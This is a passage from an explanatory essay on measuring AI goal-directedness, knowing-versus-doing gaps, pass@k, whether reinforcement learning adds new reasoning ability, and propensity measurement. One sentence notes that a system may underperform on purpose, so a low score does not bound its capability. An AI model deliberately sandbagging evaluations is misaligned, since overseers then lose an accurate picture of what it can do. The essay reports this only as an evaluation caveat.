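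Everitt and colleagues used three other tasks. In the first, the model knew the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers as equal as possible. They inferred its ability from how many arrangements it could list, how accurately it could work out the towers' heights, and how well it could pick the best arrangement. In the second, it also had to build the towers move by move, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace its own and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear. The third added noisy measurement to the second.

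The eight models tested in March and April 2025 were three GPT models from OpenAI, two Claude models from Anthropic and three Gemini models from Google. Most used less than their full capability on the two tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use, and their small shortfalls could have been due to chance.

A model could do a task imperfectly and still score high on goal-directedness. No model was perfect when it had to plan and build two equal towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built as well in the full task as when they were told exactly what to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building to instructions but did no better than the others on the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something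 fairly stable about each model.

Encouragement helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller two-block towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Both effects were larger with five blocks. Even with encouragement, its towers were far shorter than they would have been if it had fully used its capability. Another prompt might have worked better, but the shortfall wasn't simply due to a lack of emphasis in the original instructions.

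### Do small tasks reveal full ability?

The formula relies on the small tasks to estimate what the model could do. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small task needs less goal-directedness than a large one, so that a model doing only the small task will do about as well as it can.

Suppose the first model also stops measuring too early when it has only one block to measure. With full effort it would average 18.4 cm, not 18, and its true goal-directedness would be $2.1/3.4$, or about 0.62. Everitt and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. They treat the number of readings in the single-block task as a second measure of goal-directedness, and models that took more readings there mostly had higher scores on the main measure too. But if some models take few readings because they are less goal-directed, the single-block task doesn't measure their full ability, and their main scores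 are too high. The finding that most models fall short would still hold, because correcting the scores would only lower them, but the differences between models may be larger than they look.

The estimate can also be too high. The large task may require an ability that none of the small ones tests, such as joining the steps together, which is where models failed in *AgentCoMa*. If the first model could average only 17.5 cm in the full task, its goal-directedness would be $2.1/2.5$, or 0.84. Poor planning seems to explain little of the shortfall, although in three of the four tasks some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A large task might also help a model by giving it more time to notice an earlier mistake.

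A system may also underperform on purpose, so a low score does not bound its capability.

### Wrong moves on a wrong map

One way to find out why a system failed is to examine its internal activity. A model that moves away from the goal square may not be pursuing the goal, or it may represent the goal in the wrong place. Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that crossed grids. They trained a probe, a small neural network that extracts information from a model's internal activity, to work out what the model represented at each square. The map was right for about 70% of squares. It usually placed the goal and the model's position in roughly the right area, but it showed walls only vaguely.

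They then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. If the map shows what the model believed, more than half of its mistakes came from false beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

Luck could account for some of this. Where there are few walls, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so even a random move has a good chance of being right on the map. Among the grids where the model made mistakes, the figure was 88.4% in those with the fewest walls. In mazes without loops, where usually only one move is right, it was 37.4%, while a random move would be right about a quarter of the time.

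The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map (about 87% against 82.5%). The whole grid was in the prompt, so the model may have used information that the probe missed. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they reduced a blurred picture of the goal to a single square. When they allowed several possible squares for the goal and for the model's position, the moves fitted the map better than the real grid, but allowing more squares also makes more moves count as right.

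The probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues changed the model's internal activity to move the goal or the model's position, its choices changed only when they altered every layer of the network at once. Changing a single layer at the places where the probe had found the information had no effect.

The method can still show whether a model's choice fits its beliefs, which scores can't. If a probe found that a model represented the 9.0 cm block as taller than the 9.5 cm one, its choice of the shorter block would make sense. The model's remaining fault would be that it hadn't measured again.

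### Knowing the best button and pressing another

Researchers can also test what a model knows and what it does in the same response, without inferring its ability from a separate task. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a row of buttons that give random rewards. Each button has its own average reward, which the player can learn only by pressing it. The player has 50 presses and has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

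A standard solution is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It gives each button a value equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, then presses the button with the highest value. In a common version, the bonus after $t$ presses is $\sqrt{2 \ln t / n}$ for a button pressed $n$ times. Suppose that after 20 presses, red has averaged 0.5 over 16 presses and green has averaged 0.3 over four. Red's value is $0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11$ and green's is $0.3 + 1.22 = 1.52$, so UCB presses green. A button that nobody has pressed has an unlimited bonus, so the method tries every button at least once.

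Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the values and then act on them. The model identified the right button through these calculations in 87% of cases. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. 58% of the time, it made the "greedy" choice, pressing the button with the highest value among those it had already tried.

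It is unclear whether these two percentages are shares of the correct calculations or of all the model's turns. Either way, at most about a quarter of the correct calculations led to the right press. The paper's introduction gives 64% for greedy choices.

Gemma calculated which button to press but pressed another, which illustrates the gap between knowing and doing. Gemini's remark that it should probably measure again was vaguer, because it didn't specify how many readings would be worthwhile.

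The model did poorly mostly because it didn't try new buttons. When Schmied and colleagues made it try all of them first, it did almost as well as UCB. They also trained smaller Gemma models with reinforcement learning, after which the models earned more and tried more of the buttons. An extra reward for trying each new button raised the share they tried from 50% to 70%. These are small models from 2024, so the percentages probably don't apply to current ones, but the results show that a model can write down the right answer and not act on it.

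### One attempt or many

Gemma pressed the right button some of the time, and many systems succeed only occasionally. How capable such a system looks depends on how many attempts it gets. If it has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Researchers average this over all the problems in a set. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, while model B has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 of them and no chance of solving the other 40.

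| Attempts per problem | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 32 | 81% | 60% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 60% |

Model B is far better with one attempt, but model A overtakes it at 18 attempts. B therefore suits someone who asks each question once, while a programmer with an automatic test that rejects wrong answers might prefer A.

### What reinforcement learning adds

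Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve.

The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after this training. The untrained "base" models behaved like model A and the trained ones more like model B. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment,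 training raised the success rate with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the success rate with 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem could get the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set of 25 problems that the base model had solved, it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests. When a model instead learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, a method called distillation, its success rate rose for every number of attempts.

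Later work supports parts of this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the base and trained models token by token. Even where they differed most, the trained model's top choice was usually a token to which the base model had already assigned a fairly high probability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that the training changed models' outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

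### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a model can learn to solve new problems even when the total number it can solve falls. Suppose a base model can solve 75 of 100 problems within 256 attempts. If training enables it to solve five more but makes it lose the ability to solve nine others, the total falls to 71.

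They also explain why losses are common. Training usually gives the model about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the best estimate of $p$ is 1/8, and the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is $1 - (7/8)^{256}$, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't improve this figure, but it keeps making the model's most likely answers more likely and the others rarer. In one experiment, over the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems, the success rate with one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the rate with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that the problems most at risk are those the base model rarely solves.

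Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the trained model solved more problems on difficult tests than the base model when each had 256 attempts. With no successes to reinforce, the training presumably worked by making the failed answers less likely.

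This is good evidence that the total hides gains, but it doesn't prove that the gains were new abilities. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model may have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" problems, but only very rarely.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a similar explanation for why earlier studies disagreed. They found that hard problems do the most to extend what a model can solve, but long training on them makes it forget how to solve easier ones. In an unfamiliar subject there is little to forget, so the model can solve more problems overall. In a subject such as mathematics, where the base model is already strong, forgetting can outweigh the gains.

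### Giving the training something to reward

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) changed the training in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They note that a popular reinforcement learning method scores each attempt at a problem against the average for a group of attempts. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. They therefore showed the model about 20 worked solutions to problems near the limit of its ability in each of three rounds, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the success rate within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points.

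However, the worked solutions came from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues already accept that a model can learn new methods from one. The result shows that a small amount of teaching has a large effect when reinforcement learning follows it, but not that reinforcement learning alone would have been enough.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) replaces all-or-nothing rewards with partial credit. In one experiment, a model had to produce a particular film quotation, and it earned a higher reward the fewer edits its answer needed to match the quotation. The model could then learn behaviour that the base model didn't produce in repeated attempts. Partial credit is also a kind of help, since the model can learn from it which wrong answers are closer to the right one.

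*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the order of training matters. Developers often train models on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, which may leave reinforcement learning little to add. When researchers skipped that stage, reinforcement learning improved success both in one attempt and within 32 attempts. The order of training can't fully explain the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues also skipped that stage in their mathematics experiments. Success within 32 attempts is also a weaker test than success within 256.

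The clearest exception to Yue and colleagues' pattern comes from tasks with many turns, which they had suggested as a way forward. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks such as writing code, using tools and crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes. The trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts rose.

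The trained models' individual steps were no better. When both kinds of model faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better step 46.8% of the time in programming and 42.8% on the lake. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The training had mainly improved the models' ability to recover from mistakes. Recovery takes extra turns, and the trained models' advantage shrank or even reversed when they had few turns.

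Zhu and colleagues found that most of the trained model's steps were plausible under the base model when taken one at a time, but the whole sequence was very unlikely. If a task needs 20 particular steps and a model takes each with a probability of one half, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. Whether such a model "already had" the ability is partly a matter of definition, because it could take every step but would almost never complete the task.

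### The state of the base model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no single answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more common. If it can do each step but almost never joins them, the problem is composition. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably needs other training before reinforcement learning.

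Qu cites work by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions but withheld their combinations. A model might learn to reverse a word and to double its last letter, but never see both done in sequence. Reinforcement learning could teach such combinations. But in Qu's own experiments with three small models, even a model that did every step reliably could fail to improve if it never produced a complete solution during training, because there was nothing to reward. A modest number of worked combinations was enough for learning to start.

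Qu's answer seems the best available, since it accounts for most of the results on both sides. It also fits the failures in *AgentCoMa*. The line between "rare" and "absent" still depends on how many attempts someone is willing to run.

The length of training probably matters too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that short training mostly taught a model to format its answers correctly, but another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when formatting didn't affect the score. Most experiments in this dispute used open models with no more than 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about what the leading companies' training adds.

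### When more is not better

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a goal. Unlike a capability, a propensity can be too strong. If the goal is to build a tower from blocks, a model that measures each block once will build a poor tower, but a model that measures each block 10,000 times may never build anything.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express this difference mathematically. They start with a standard model of test results, in which the chance of success on a question is

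$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's capability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ is how sharply the chance of success depends on the difference between them. The chance of success always rises with capability. With $a = 1$, it is 50% when capability equals difficulty, 88% when capability is two points higher, and 98% when it is four points higher.

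For a propensity, each question has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and success is likely only between them:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}.$$

The first factor falls when the propensity is too weak, and the second falls when it is too strong. Here $r$ is half the width of the band, and $a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$ makes the edges sharper when the band is narrow. The denominator makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. If the upper limit is infinite, the propensity can never be too strong, and the formula becomes the one for capability.

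Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The expected winnings are \$10, \$15 and \$5, so the second option is best if the metric is expected money. A very cautious system takes the \$10, and a reckless one goes for the \$500. On their scale of risk aversion, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With $a = 1$, the chances of choosing correctly are:

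| Risk aversion | Chance of success |
|---:|---:|
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 17% |

A system at 2 probably fails even if it can calculate expected values perfectly. The band also depends on the metric. For someone who needs exactly \$10 for the bus home, the certain \$10 is the best choice, so a much more cautious system would succeed.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measure a system's propensity by asking it many questions with known bands and finding the value of $\theta$ that makes its pattern of successes and failures most likely. They did this for twelve language models and four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. They used easy questions so that failures would reflect propensities more than a lack of ability. Another language model, GPT-4.1,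 set the bands using written guidelines.

The models differed considerably without any instructions. Llama 3.2 had a risk aversion of −2.79, which is close to reckless, while Llama 3.3 had 0.78. Prompting a model to be, for example, more or less cautious usually shifted its measured propensity by about as much as intended, though a few models hardly responded to prompts about introversion. A measured propensity therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and may not carry over to the same model with a different prompt.

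### Do propensities help predict success?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether information about propensities helps predict which questions a model will get right. They trained one set of predictors on the capabilities that each question requires, and another on both the capabilities and the propensities. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

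They first used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model that always gave an answer would often be wrong. Adding propensities usually improved the score by 0.02 to 0.03. For example, the average rose from 0.673 to 0.693 for models that were not pushed towards overconfidence or caution.

They then used six existing tests that had not been designed with propensities in mind, including law school and university admissions tests. When the predictors had already seen other questions from the same tests, propensities added 0.0015, which was not statistically significant. When the predictors had never seen the test, propensities added 0.019, a significant improvement that appeared in 10 of the 12 models.

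These gains are small, but the second result is more useful because people usually want to know how a system will do on tasks that nobody has tested. A predictor trained on the same test can perhaps learn which questions cause trouble without information about why. On a new test, it helps to know that overconfidence lowers performance on a particular question. Propensities might also matter more in long tasks, where a tendency to stop early or take risks has many chances to affect the result, but these experiments used only single questions.

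Four propensities cover very little of what a system might tend to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides guidelines and 8,376 questions for 28 propensities, including impatience for rewards, competitiveness, conscientiousness and respect for tradition. Language models wrote the questions and set the bands. To check the questions, a model that didn't know the intended bands estimated their limits on a scale from −3 to 3. It placed both limits within one point of the intended ones for 83% of the questions, but matched both exactly for only 31%. Romero and colleagues haven't yet used the questions to measure the propensities of any AI system.
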